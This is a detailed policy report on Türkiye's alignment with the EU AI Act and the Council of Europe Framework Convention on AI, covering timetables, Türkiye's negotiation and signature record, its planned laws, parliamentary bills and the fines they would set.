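# Türkiye's alignment with the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe AI Convention

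## The two European instruments and Türkiye's obligations towards them

Two European legal texts deal specifically with artificial intelligence. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a binding EU law that sets duties for the makers and users of AI systems according to the risk the systems carry. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is a treaty by which states undertake to keep the use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has been open for signature since 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It has 46 member countries, including all EU members, and the European Court of Human Rights is part of it. Türkiye is a member of the Council of Europe and a candidate for EU membership, so its relationship to each text is different.

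### The AI Act

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by their use. It bans some practices outright, such as offering an app that turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a nude without that person's consent. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, may go on sale only after they meet strict requirements. Lighter transparency duties apply to systems such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are talking to a machine. A spelling checker is subject to almost none of these rules. A separate chapter covers the large general-purpose models on which chatbots run.

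Most of the Act concerns high-risk AI systems. Their providers must manage risks, train and test on data of adequate quality, keep technical documentation and run a quality management system. Before a product or system goes on the market, it must also undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement in its summary of these uses. The second is through Annex I, which lists existing EU product laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices, and covers AI that is a safety component of such products or is itself one of them. The distinction matters a good deal for Türkiye because its customs union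 with the EU covers goods but leaves out most services.

The duties fall on providers, deployers (those who use a system professionally), importers and distributors. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, they apply to firms anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, including Turkish firms.

The two upper bands of fines under the AI Act are up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking a ban, and up to €15 million or 3% for failing to mark AI-generated output, whichever is higher in each case (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a newsletter on AI law). National authorities do most of the enforcing, but the European Commission's AI Office has sole charge of certain systems, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms.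 The Office can inspect premises in the EU and can also impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the Act was due to apply. It postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for the uses in Annex III and 12 months for the products in Annex I, and notes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The Act's general starting date did not change, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026* (2026) confirms. As of December 2026, the dates are as follows.

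| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff AI literacy, the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, the governance system, most penalty provisions |
| 2 August 2026 | General application, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; marking duty for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
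| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) running |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products in Annex I |

The August 2026 step is the most visible to ordinary users. The Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı described it for Turkish readers two days before it took effect. Chatbots and AI agents must identify themselves as AI. AI-generated images, video, sound and some text must carry machine-readable marks, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. AI-generated text on matters of public interest also needs a notice unless a human has reviewed it. Organisations that use AI to read emotions or to sort people by biometric traits must inform the people concerned. From the same date, the Commission and the national market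 surveillance authorities could use their powers to inspect and impose sanctions.

On 2 December the list of banned practices grew from eight to ten. The additions cover child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person made without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks these bans by marketing a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly produces it. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for that purpose.

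A provider may also keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the new requirements if at least one unit of the same type and model lawfully reached the EU market before the relevant date. This exemption ends once the provider significantly changes the design.

All this makes the Act hard to align with. A legislature outside the EU that copied the 2024 text would now lack two bans and have the wrong dates for the high-risk duties. Copying the text would also not be enough, since much of the Act is addressed to governments, which must name market surveillance authorities, designate the bodies that carry out conformity assessments, and open a sandbox. Some EU members are also behind. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper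 framework for enforcing the new ban.

### The Convention

The Convention has no list of high-risk products and no conformity assessment. Its duties fall on states, and it states them as principles. The Turkish-language brochure on the treaty, the Council of Europe's *Yapay Zekâ ve İnsan Hakları, Demokrasi ve Hukukun Üstünlüğü Hakkında Çerçeve Sözleşme*, names seven:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
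- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- transparency and oversight
- accountability and responsibility
- reliability
- safe innovation

Some of the Convention's requirements are fairly concrete. People affected by an AI system must be able to get enough information to contest its use and any decision based substantially on it. They must also have an authority to complain to. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI system instead of a human being. The state must ensure that risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are assessed repeatedly, and it must consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium. The Convention leaves each party to decide which uses those are, whereas the AI Act lists ten prohibited uses.

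The Convention applies in full to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf, so a ministry that used an algorithm to process benefit claims could not avoid these obligations by hiring a contractor. The exceptions are broad. Parties need not apply the Convention to activities that protect national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The Convention does not cover national defence at all, and it covers research and development only where testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

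Article 3(1)(b) lets each party either apply the Convention's principles and obligations directly to other private actors or address the risks they create by "other measures". The state formally declares its choice when it signs or ratifies the Convention, and may amend it later. When it announced the treaty, the Council of Europe attributed this choice to differences between legal systems around the world. The non-members that helped draft the treaty included Canada, Japan and the United States.

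If a bank uses AI to refuse loans, the first option would bring its customers within the Convention's guarantees of information and challenge, through whatever national law gives them effect. Under the second, the government might rely on existing banking and data protection law, or pass a new AI statute, and argue that this deals with the risk. Its measures must fit the treaty's object and purpose, and the state remains bound by its other human rights obligations, but the government still has wide discretion. Two countries could both ratify and leave their companies under very different duties, so anyone who wants to know what a ratification means for the private sector has to read the accompanying declaration.

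The Convention sets no fines, so any penalty for a company or an official would have to come from national law. Each party must set up an independent mechanism to oversee compliance. A Conference of the Parties, made up of their official representatives, examines how far each party has carried out the treaty and makes recommendations.

### Türkiye's position

Members of the Council of Europe do not have to join every treaty it produces. Türkiye, a long-standing member, can choose whether to sign the AI Convention and had not done so by late October 2026. It is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, an older and separate treaty that every member state has signed. The Court in Strasbourg supervises that treaty's application. A Turkish citizen wronged by a public authority's algorithm might therefore have a case there on grounds of privacy or fair trial, but would have to argue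 it from general rights rather than the AI Convention's AI-specific duties.

As an EU candidate, Türkiye has to adopt the acquis, the whole body of EU law, which includes the AI Act, before it can join. The accession talks, which are divided by subject into chapters, have been stalled since 2018. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said in November 2025 that the decline of democratic standards, judicial independence and fundamental rights had "de facto frozen" the process, according to Daily Sabah's *Top EU diplomat hails Türkiye as key partner, backs enlargement* (2025). The talks were still stalled when the Commission published its 2026 report on Türkiye, and the enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, again dated the standstill to 2018, according to the news site Haberler's *AB'nin 2026 Türkiye Raporu, 218 milyar avroluk ticaret hacmine dikkat çekti* (2026). In *Regarding the European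 Commission's 2026 Report on Türkiye* (2026), Türkiye's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the EU's approach prejudiced and unfair and rejected the report's allegations on the political criteria.

Three accession chapters bear on AI, and only one of them is open. Chapter 10, on digital transformation and media, has been open since December 2008. Because of a dispute over Cyprus, EU governments have blocked Chapter 1, on the free movement of goods, and seven other chapters until Türkiye fully implements the Additional Protocol, which extends the customs union to the newer EU members. Cyprus itself has blocked Chapter 23, on the judiciary and fundamental rights. Even having a chapter open achieves little at present, because the EU will not close any chapter while the dispute over the Protocol lasts.

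The blocked chapter on goods is perhaps the most relevant to the AI Act. One of the four conditions for opening it is a comprehensive strategy for building the administrative capacity that EU market surveillance law requires. Market surveillance authorities enforce the Act inside the EU. So the EU had identified a gap in Turkish enforcement capacity in a 2007 screening report, long before it drafted an AI law.

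Türkiye can pass any laws it likes while a chapter is blocked, and for goods it has a reason to follow EU rules that is separate from membership. The customs union, in place since the end of 1995, commits Türkiye to adopt EU technical rules for industrial products. Trade between the two sides was €218 billion, according to the Commission's 2026 report. *Türkiye's National Action Plan for the EU Accession 2025-2028*, the Directorate for EU Affairs' list of planned EU-related laws, accordingly places the planned by-law on the AI Act under chapter 1, titles it a framework for "products containing artificial intelligence systems", and includes the protection of trade among its aims. Judging by that title, the by-law matches the Act's product rules in Annex I better than its rules on hiring or credit scoring.

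### What alignment means

Neither instrument binds the Turkish state today. Under its final article, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113) — Final provisions*, the AI Act is directly applicable in all EU member states, so their courts apply it without any national act of adoption. It has no such force in Türkiye. A Turkish company that sells an AI system in the EU must comply with the Act there, but the Act creates no duties for the company's sales in Türkiye or for Turkish ministries. If Türkiye joined the EU, the Act would apply automatically. Until then, alignment means that Türkiye voluntarily writes equivalent rules into its own law, which no EU institution can enforce.

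Alignment with the Convention begins with a foreign policy decision to sign it. Signing formally shows that a state intends to join, but does not make it a party. The state agrees to be bound when it later ratifies the Convention, and its obligations become binding once the treaty is in force for that state. It still has to pass legislation, because principles this general have little effect until national law specifies who must do what. A country could therefore ratify the Convention and remain far from alignment with the AI Act, or copy the Act closely without ever signing the Convention.

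Progress on both can be judged by five steps, though two of them exist only for the Convention.

1. **Negotiate.** For the Convention this meant taking part in the drafting, which ended with its adoption in May 2024. For the AI Act it means the accession talks, in which a candidate negotiates how and when it will adopt EU law and has no vote on what that law contains.
2. **Sign.** This applies to the Convention alone, and commits Türkiye to little.
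3. **Ratify.** Also for the Convention alone. The text to read beside the ratification is the declaration on private actors.
4. **Legislate.** The test for the AI Act is a Turkish law in force, with comparable bans, high-risk duties and penalties, measured against the Act as amended in 2026. For the Convention it is a set of rules, in one statute or several, that gives people the promised information, complaint routes and remedies, against public authorities first of all.
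5. **Enforce.** Both instruments need a working authority with staff and powers. The Convention requires its oversight mechanism to be independent, and a law modelled on the Act would also need bodies competent to assess high-risk systems and a record of inspections and, where firms break the rules, fines.

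## Joining the Council of Europe convention: negotiation, signature and ratification

Türkiye helped to negotiate the Convention but has not signed it, and its government plans a ratification law for 2028.

### Negotiation

Two Council of Europe committees prepared the treaty. An ad hoc committee (CAHAI) began examining in 2019 whether an AI treaty was feasible. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), formed in 2022, drafted and negotiated the text, as Daily Sabah recounts. Türkiye took part in both, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose Turkish chapter comes from the Istanbul firm Yazıcıoğlu Legal.

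The Turkish team was small at first. The Council of Europe's *Members of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists five Turkish members. Four of them, including the lawyer Işıl Selen Denemeç, worked for the Turkish presidency's Digital Transformation Office. The fifth, Eren Sözüer, was a research assistant in Istanbul University's law faculty.

Türkiye had the largest delegation of any member state by the last stage of the talks. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2024) includes 27 Turkish names for CAI's plenary of 11–14 March 2024, two months before the Council of Europe adopted the treaty. The United Kingdom had the next largest delegation, with 14. Twelve of the Turkish delegates came from the Foreign Ministry, including its Directorate for EU Affairs, and six came from the Digital Transformation Office. Five were judges working in the Ministry of Justice,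 and four came from the Ministry of Industry and Technology. The list is weak evidence of influence, but it suggests that the ministries that would have to handle ratification knew the text before its adoption.

The positions these delegates argued for are not publicly known. Türkiye does not appear to have published a position on whether the treaty should bind private companies directly or how wide the national security exemption should be, so it is unclear whether the compromises on those two points suited Türkiye.

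Türkiye stayed involved after the treaty opened for signature. Denemeç, by then head of the office's legal department, attended CAI's November 2025 plenary in person, and the Council of Europe lists seven more Turkish participants who joined online. One was an adviser at the AI institute of TÜBİTAK, the state research council. CAI's successor, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), met for the first time in April 2026 and elected Denemeç to its nine-member Bureau. The term is two years, according to the Council of Europe's *Chair of the CDNET*.

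Until the Convention enters into force, CDNET acts as its custodian, and its mandate from the Council of Europe includes promoting signatures and ratifications. Türkiye has a seat on CDNET's Bureau but has not signed the Convention. The other eight countries on the Bureau have signed it or belong to the EU, which has signed.

The only Turkish position in the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) on that April meeting is an objection to giving observer status to a non-governmental organisation, the International Network Against Cyber Hate, which did not concern the treaty's content. The committee at first accepted the objection unanimously. The Netherlands had the matter reopened the next day, and the members then failed to agree on whether to refer it to the Committee of Ministers, so they postponed that decision until June. In the same report, North Macedonia announced a signing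 ceremony and the EU said that it would soon ratify, but the report contains no Turkish statement about signing.

### Signature

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, and Türkiye is not among them. Albania signed most recently, on 15 June 2026. No later signature appears to have been announced as of early December.

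Six of the 21 are not members of the Council of Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay and the EU itself. The other 15 are members of the Council but not of the EU. The EU signed on the opening day and ratified on 15 May 2026. The vote of consent two months earlier was 455 to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). When it ratified, the EU declared that the Convention is to apply, within the limits of EU competence, wherever the EU treaties do. The absence of separate signatures from France, Germany and the other 25 EU countries is therefore little evidence of their attitude to the treaty.

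Türkiye is best compared with the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Of these, 15 have signed the convention, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. Türkiye sent more people to the March 2024 plenary than the other three non-signatories. Azerbaijan and Monaco each sent one person, and Serbia sent nobody.

Among the nine candidates for EU membership, only two have not signed.

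| EU candidate | Date of signature |
|---|---|
| Georgia | 5 September 2024 |
| Moldova | 5 September 2024 |
| Montenegro | 5 November 2024 |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 9 December 2025 |
| North Macedonia | 8 May 2026 |
| Albania | 15 June 2026 |
| Serbia | Not signed |
| Türkiye | Not signed |

In early December 2025, Türkiye was one of five candidates that had not signed the convention. Three of the others have since signed, leaving Türkiye and one other, so its absence stands out more than it did a year ago.

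The Turkish government does not appear to have given an official reason for the delay. Parliament's timetable cannot be the cause, because the executive can sign a treaty without a parliamentary vote. Türkiye has also continued to sign other Council of Europe treaties. Its ambassador in Strasbourg signed a protocol on doping in sport on 20 January 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Türkiye signs the Additional Protocol to the Anti-Doping Convention* (2026).

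Outside commentary has been more hopeful than the facts so far justify. Dogan Kosterit (2025), in *The Turkish Artificial Intelligence Law Proposal*, counted "plans to sign" the Convention among the promising developments in Turkish AI policy. The March 2025 article gave no date for these plans, and there seems to be no official announcement of them.

The government may want to settle its own AI law before it takes on international duties, though that would explain a late ratification better than a missing signature. Other states have signed first and adapted their laws afterwards. At the April 2026 meeting, the signatories Moldova, Canada and Israel described their continuing work to adapt domestic frameworks and speed up ratification. Türkiye could do the same with little legal burden.

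### Ratification

Under Article 90 of the Turkish constitution, parliament must first pass a law approving the ratification of a treaty of this kind. The law permits but does not oblige the president to ratify the treaty, which he does by a decision published in the Official Gazette. The government then deposits an instrument of ratification with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, and only this step expresses Türkiye's consent to be bound internationally.

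Article 90 also gives ratification more weight in Türkiye than it has in many countries. A treaty in force has the status of a law, and a treaty on fundamental rights prevails over an ordinary statute that conflicts with it. The AI Convention would probably count as such a treaty. If Türkiye ratified it, a person challenging a public authority's algorithm could cite it in a Turkish court, although its principles are so general that a direct conflict with a statute might be hard to show.

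The government has scheduled only the parliamentary step. In the National Action Plan, Türkiye's Directorate for EU Affairs lists a law on the ratification of the Convention as measure 10 of chapter 23, on the judiciary and fundamental rights, with 2028 as the estimated date. It names the Digital Transformation Office, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the Directorate itself as the responsible or related bodies. It does not list the Ministry of Justice, although the ministry sent five judges to the drafting committee. The list may be out of date, since *AI laws and regulation in Türkiye*, by the law firm CMS, describes a December 2025 change to the bodies that carry out national AI policy.

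The plan contains no date for signing, which is a gap because a member of the Council of Europe must sign the Convention before ratifying it. If Türkiye keeps to 2028 for the law, it has to sign by then.

The Convention is not yet in force. Article 30, in the text circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The Convention then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period. A fifth ratification in mid-January, for example, would bring it into force on 1 May.

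So far only the EU has ratified the convention. Its ratification counts towards the five needed for entry into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member state. At least four more ratifications are needed, and Türkiye's would count towards both totals. Even if Türkiye ratified promptly, its duties under the convention would not take effect until enough others had ratified.

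### The precedent of the data protection treaty

The same chapter of the plan includes a similar measure with an earlier date, a law to ratify Treaty no. 223. This 2018 protocol updates Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. The ratification law was to come in 2025, and should follow a reform bringing Türkiye's data protection law into line with EU standards, also planned for 2025. It is unclear whether Türkiye met either date, so the example is more useful for showing the planned order of the steps than for judging whether Türkiye keeps to its deadlines.

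The plan's entry for treaty no. 223 puts the domestic reform before the international commitment. The plan sets no such condition for the AI Convention, but it schedules both the ratification law and a general AI law for 2028. If the government again put domestic reform first, a delay to the AI law would also delay ratification.

Türkiye can take decades to ratify a Council of Europe treaty after signing it. It signed Convention 108, the data protection treaty, in January 1981 and ratified it in 2016, the year parliament passed the country's first general data protection law. A Turkish signature on the AI Convention would therefore be a poor guide to when ratification would follow.

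### The choice on private companies

Türkiye would also have to choose under Article 3(1)(b) between applying the Convention to private companies and taking other measures. The Dutch Treaty Database records declarations from only three of the 21 signatories, and each declaration is a different model that Türkiye could follow.

Norway made the simplest commitment, declaring when it signed that it would apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI of the Convention to the activities of private actors. If Türkiye made the same declaration, it would need rules covering companies in every sector.

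The EU chose the same option but named the law it would use to implement it. Its declaration covers private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there, and relies on the AI Act, supported by other EU law. Türkiye could make a similar declaration only if it had a comparable law to name. According to Chambers, it had enacted no AI-specific legislation as of April 2026. The planned by-law on products containing AI would be too narrow for this purpose.

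Ukraine, an EU candidate like Türkiye, took the second option. It declared that it would take "other appropriate measures" towards private entities, consistent with the Convention's object and purpose, but did not say what those measures would be. This is currently the easiest model for Türkiye to adopt because it does not depend on a new law, but it would leave Turkish companies and their customers knowing the least about what to expect.

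The government has not publicly indicated which option it prefers. Timing may determine its choice. If Türkiye ratified before it had a general AI law, a declaration like Ukraine's would be the safest, and Türkiye could amend it once such a law was in force.

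## Turkish deadlines and bills for a law modelled on the EU AI Act

Türkiye does not appear to have a general AI law as of early December 2026, although AI legislation has been promised in official documents since 2024. The government currently plans such a law for 2028. A bill for a general AI law has been in parliament since June 2024, but it may well not pass and would reproduce only a small part of the EU AI Act.

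### The official deadlines

| Document | Published | What it promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 AI action plan | July 2024 | National rules on developing, using and marketing AI | End of 2025, when the plan ended |
| Medium-Term Programme 2026–2028 | September 2025 | Turkish legislation harmonised with the AI Act | Third quarter of 2026 |
| National Action Plan for EU Accession | October 2025 | Road map for alignment with EU digital laws | 2025 |
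| Same plan | October 2025 | By-law on products containing AI | 2027 |
| Same plan | October 2025 | AI law | 2028 |
| AI Action Plan 2026–2030 | August 2026 | Guide to risk levels, with annexes for each sector | Within 12 months |
| Medium-Term Programme 2027–2029 | September 2026 | No AI law mentioned in the official announcement | None given there |

Action 4.1 of the *National AI Strategy 2024-2025 Action Plan (Turkey)* (2024), in the English translation published by AGORA, called for national rules "in line with international norms" and did not mention the AI Act. Four months after the plan ended, Türkiye had still enacted no AI-specific legislation.

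The government's economic programme, Resmî Gazete's *Orta Vadeli Program (2026-2028)* (2025), later set a firmer deadline. According to Chambers, the programme commits Türkiye to harmonising its legislation with the AI Act by the third quarter of 2026. Türkiye appears to have missed this deadline, since no general AI law seems to have passed by the end of the quarter on 30 September or since then. Six weeks before the deadline, the new AI Action Plan still described the legal framework as something the government would create.

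The economic programme's deadline for harmonising was doubtful from the start. Only a month after the programme came out, the accession plan from Türkiye's Directorate for EU Affairs gave 2027 and 2028 for its two AI measures. The dates are compatible only if "harmonising" meant something less than adopting rules, such as finishing a draft, and the government does not appear to have published a draft either. The accession plan is probably the better guide because it lists each measure separately and cites the AI Act as the EU law to match, though it calls its dates estimates.

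The by-law is due a year before the law, probably because it could be based on Türkiye's existing general law on product safety, no. 7223, which covers products containing AI. Rules on hiring or credit scoring could hardly be based on that law.

The Turkish delay leaves the country less far behind the EU because the EU has postponed its own high-risk duties. When the government chose the third quarter of 2026, the duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III were due to start in August 2026 and those for products in August 2027. They now start in December 2027 and August 2028. A Turkish by-law adopted in 2027 would come before the EU's product duties, and a law adopted in 2028 would come one to thirteen months after the duties for sensitive uses. Türkiye is already behind on the parts of the Act that the EU did not postpone, including most of the bans and transparency duties.

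The Trade Ministry and the Directorate for EU Affairs were to produce the road map after a study of how EU digital laws, including the AI Act, affect Turkish trade and investment. The road map's stated purpose was to guard against new trade barriers. It is unclear whether the two bodies have published it.

The newest economic programme may contain another deadline for an AI law. Its official announcement, Strateji ve Bütçe Başkanlığı's *Orta Vadeli Program (2027-2029)* (2026), treats AI as a strategic field for research and production and as a tool for tax inspectors. It does not mention an AI law, but such announcements omit most individual measures. It says that the 2027 Presidential Annual Programme will set out the first year's measures, so that programme is the next place to look for a deadline.

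### The responsible bodies

The accession plan lists the presidency's Digital Transformation Office first among the bodies responsible for the AI law. According to CMS, Türkiye had abolished that office in March 2025, about seven months before the plan came out, and concentrated cybersecurity and some digital policy in the Cybersecurity Presidency.

Two directorates have held the main responsibilities for AI since December 2025. The Directorate General of National Technology and Artificial Intelligence, in the Ministry of Industry and Technology, leads national AI policy. The Public AI Directorate, under the Cybersecurity Presidency, coordinates the use of AI across public institutions.

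The AI Action Plan makes the ministry and the Cybersecurity Presidency jointly responsible for regulation. The accession plan also names both for the by-law and the AI law, so they have presumably inherited the abolished office's share of the work. There seems to be no public statement of which one is drafting the law. A National AI Board chaired by the president is to approve yearly plans and settle disputes between institutions over their powers.

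The plan leaves binding inspections and penalties to existing sector regulators, such as the banking and telecommunications authorities, instead of creating a single AI regulator. A new National AI Ethics Board will publish guidance and pass on complaints from the public, but it will not have these powers. The AI Act also allows a country to have several supervisory authorities, as long as one of them serves as the single point of contact.

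### The AI Action Plan 2026–2030

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan presented Türkiye's AI Action Plan on 13 June 2026, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye launches AI Action Plan with $10B investment pledge* (2026). A presidential circular put it into effect on 18 August, according to Moroglu Arseven's *The Presidential Circular on the Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Was Published*. Most of the plan's 16 actions concern training, data, computing power and investment.

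Action 4 deals with regulation. In the Turkish text, Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı's *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı* (2026), the ministry promises a national legal and ethical framework that takes the EU's "proportionate risk approach" into account. This is a weaker commitment than the economic programme's promise to harmonise legislation with the Act. The framework is to have three levels of duties:

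- **Low risk:** simple checklists.
- **Medium risk:** a short algorithmic impact assessment, which is a written study of a system's likely effects on people.
- **High impact:** a longer assessment, a public summary of the model and a detailed technical file for the supervising authority.

The high-impact group resembles the Act's list of sensitive uses and includes education, employment, social benefits, credit assessment, biometric recognition, policing and justice. It is broader than the Act's list in also covering health and any application that directly affects children or vulnerable groups, but it does not name critical infrastructure or border control, which the Act does. High-impact systems are to undergo technical tests before use and at each major update.

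The first-year targets are narrower than the framework. The government wants to publish the risk guide and set up the Ethics Board by August 2027. It also wants every newly introduced high-impact system in the public sector to have an impact assessment and a public summary by then. This last target would cover a state hospital that introduced AI to prioritise patients, but not a private hospital using the same software.

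Action 4 does not list banned practices or set fines, and its targets do not include a law. CMS classes Türkiye's earlier AI strategy and action plans as soft law, which companies have no legal duty to follow, and the new plan appears to have the same status.

The plan promises regulatory sandboxes in at least five sectors, including finance, health and energy. This is the part of the plan closest to being put into practice. Türkiye's banking regulator and the Credit Bureau already offer financial firms a controlled environment for testing AI models.

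### The 2024 AI Bill

The bill reached parliament on 24 June 2024, less than two weeks after the EU adopted the AI Act. It is not a government bill. CMS reports that the bill is moving slowly through committee because the party behind it has few seats, and that it may not pass in its current form.

| | 2024 AI Bill | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 articles | 113 articles and 13 annexes in the 2024 text |
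| Definition of AI | Computer systems that perform human-like cognitive functions | Machine-based systems that infer from input how to produce outputs, with varying autonomy |
| Risk classes | "High-risk" systems, not defined | Detailed lists of high-risk uses and products, with lighter duties for other systems |
| Prohibited uses | Fines for them, but no article listing them | Ten banned practices |
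| General-purpose models | No article on them | A separate chapter |
| Supervisor | Unnamed "supervisory authorities" | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office |
| Start | On publication | In stages from 2025 to 2028 |

*Turkiye's Artificial Intelligence Law Proposal* (Gürkaynak, Yıldız and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed comparison of the two texts. It finds that the bill names principles similar to the Act's, such as transparency and fairness, without explaining how to apply them. It also criticises the bill for having no connection to Turkish law on product safety and liability. The missing connection matters because the government's own plan starts with a by-law on products.

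The bill's main weakness is its undefined terms. It requires high-risk systems to be registered and to undergo conformity assessment, but a company selling exam-marking software could not tell from the text whether this applied to it or where to register. The heaviest fine is for using "prohibited AI applications", yet none of the bill's eight articles is devoted to defining them. CMS expects secondary legislation to fill in the details, probably in line with the Act. The government would then make the most important choices instead of parliament, and companies would be waiting for them with the bill already in force.

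The definitions of the parties are also unclear. One covers both firms that distribute AI systems commercially and firms that use them, while another covers distributors who market and sell them. The EU AI Act separates these roles because a shop selling a system and an employer using it have different duties.

### The fines in the 2024 AI Bill

The bill's fines use the EU's figures, but in lira instead of euros. The top fine is 35 million lira or up to 7% of annual turnover, compared with €35 million or 7% in the Act. The middle tier is 15 million lira or 3%. The fine for false information is 7.5 million lira or 1.5%. The 1.5% seems to come from the EU's political agreement of December 2023, since the Act as adopted has 1%.

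The fixed sum of 35 million lira was worth about €1 million when the bill was submitted, at about 35 lira to the euro. By November 2025 the rate was about 49 lira to the euro, and it was worth about €700,000. Its value will probably keep falling, as Strateji ve Bütçe Başkanlığı expects inflation of 28.4% at the end of 2026.

The percentage does not lose value in this way, and it sets the maximum fine for most large companies. Seven per cent of turnover exceeds the bill's fixed sum once turnover passes 500 million lira, or about €14 million at the June 2024 rate. Under the Act, the equivalent threshold is €500 million. The table below shows the maximum fine for three companies at the June 2024 rate. It assumes that the higher of the two amounts applies under the bill, as it normally does under the Act. For small and medium-sized firms, the Act applies the lower amount.

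| Annual turnover | Top fine under the bill | Top fine under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| €5 million (small firm) | €1 million | €350,000 |
| €300 million (large firm) | €21 million | €35 million |
| €1 billion (large firm) | €70 million | €70 million |

The bill would therefore be harsher than the Act on a small firm, milder on many large ones and about equal for the largest. The comparison for the largest firms depends on what counts as turnover. The Act uses worldwide turnover, whereas CMS's summary of the bill mentions only "annual turnover". If that meant turnover in Türkiye alone, a multinational company would face a much lower maximum fine under the bill.

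### Narrower bills

Several later bills would regulate particular harms from AI by amending existing laws. The broadest, dated 7 November 2025 according to Moroglu Arseven's *Draft Law Proposing Amendments To Certain Laws Regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would change five laws. Chambers lists a December 2025 bill as a separate proposal, though it too would amend the Internet Law and require labels.

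Parts of the November 2025 bill resemble the AI Act. Deepfakes would need a permanent label identifying them as AI-generated. Developers would have to keep training data traceable, test their systems for security weaknesses and provide human oversight for high-risk categories. The Act has comparable duties, though mostly for high-risk systems. The bill is much stricter than the Act in requiring the datasets used in AI systems to be anonymous. Taken literally, this could rule out a medical system trained on identifiable patient records, even if the patients had agreed.

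Other parts have no counterpart in the Act. Content providers and AI developers would have six hours to remove or block deepfakes and AI-generated content that violates personal rights or endangers public security. A user who directed an AI system to commit a crime would be liable as the perpetrator, and the developer could face an increased penalty if the system's design or training had made the crime possible. The telecommunications authority could order the immediate blocking of AI-generated content that affected public order or election security. Türkiye already blocks such material under general law. For example, an investigation in July 2025 into allegedly insulting output from the chatbot Grok led to blocking orders.

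Fines for breaking the labelling rule would range from 500,000 to 5 million lira, or roughly €10,000 to €100,000 at the November 2025 exchange rate. The bill has no general list of banned practices, no conformity assessment and no rules specific to general-purpose models, so it would not be a Turkish equivalent of the EU AI Act even if parliament passed it in full.

The December 2025 bill would require a visible label on all images, sound and text made with AI. According to CMS, the bill would also link the spreading of unlabelled content to the existing crime of publicly disseminating misleading information. The Act requires visible notices mainly for deepfakes and for unreviewed text on matters of public interest. A shop that used AI to write a product description would need a visible notice under the bill but generally not under the Act.

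The remaining bills are further from the Act:

- A digital copyright bill of December 2025 deals with AI-generated or reused content and fair payment for it.
- A data protection bill of January 2026 would create strict liability for sharing AI-generated content about people without authorisation, with fines for platforms of up to 5% of annual turnover per violation.
- A copyright bill of April 2026 would make developers obtain licences for the works they use in training.

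### The labelling rules under consideration

The government itself is now considering a labelling requirement. *Türkiye considers labeling requirements for AI-generated content*, published by Hürriyet Daily News on 18 November 2026, reports that it may form part of the 13th Judicial Reform Package. The article relies on another newspaper's unnamed sources in the Justice Ministry, so the details could easily change. If the ministry adopts the idea, it should have a better chance in parliament than the 2024 AI Bill.

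Requiring labels would bring Türkiye closer to the Act's transparency duties. Most of these duties kept their start date of August 2026, according to the law firm Erdem & Erdem. Turkish companies that offer chatbots or image generators in the EU therefore already have to meet them, so similar Turkish rules would add less work for these companies than for firms that sell only in Türkiye.

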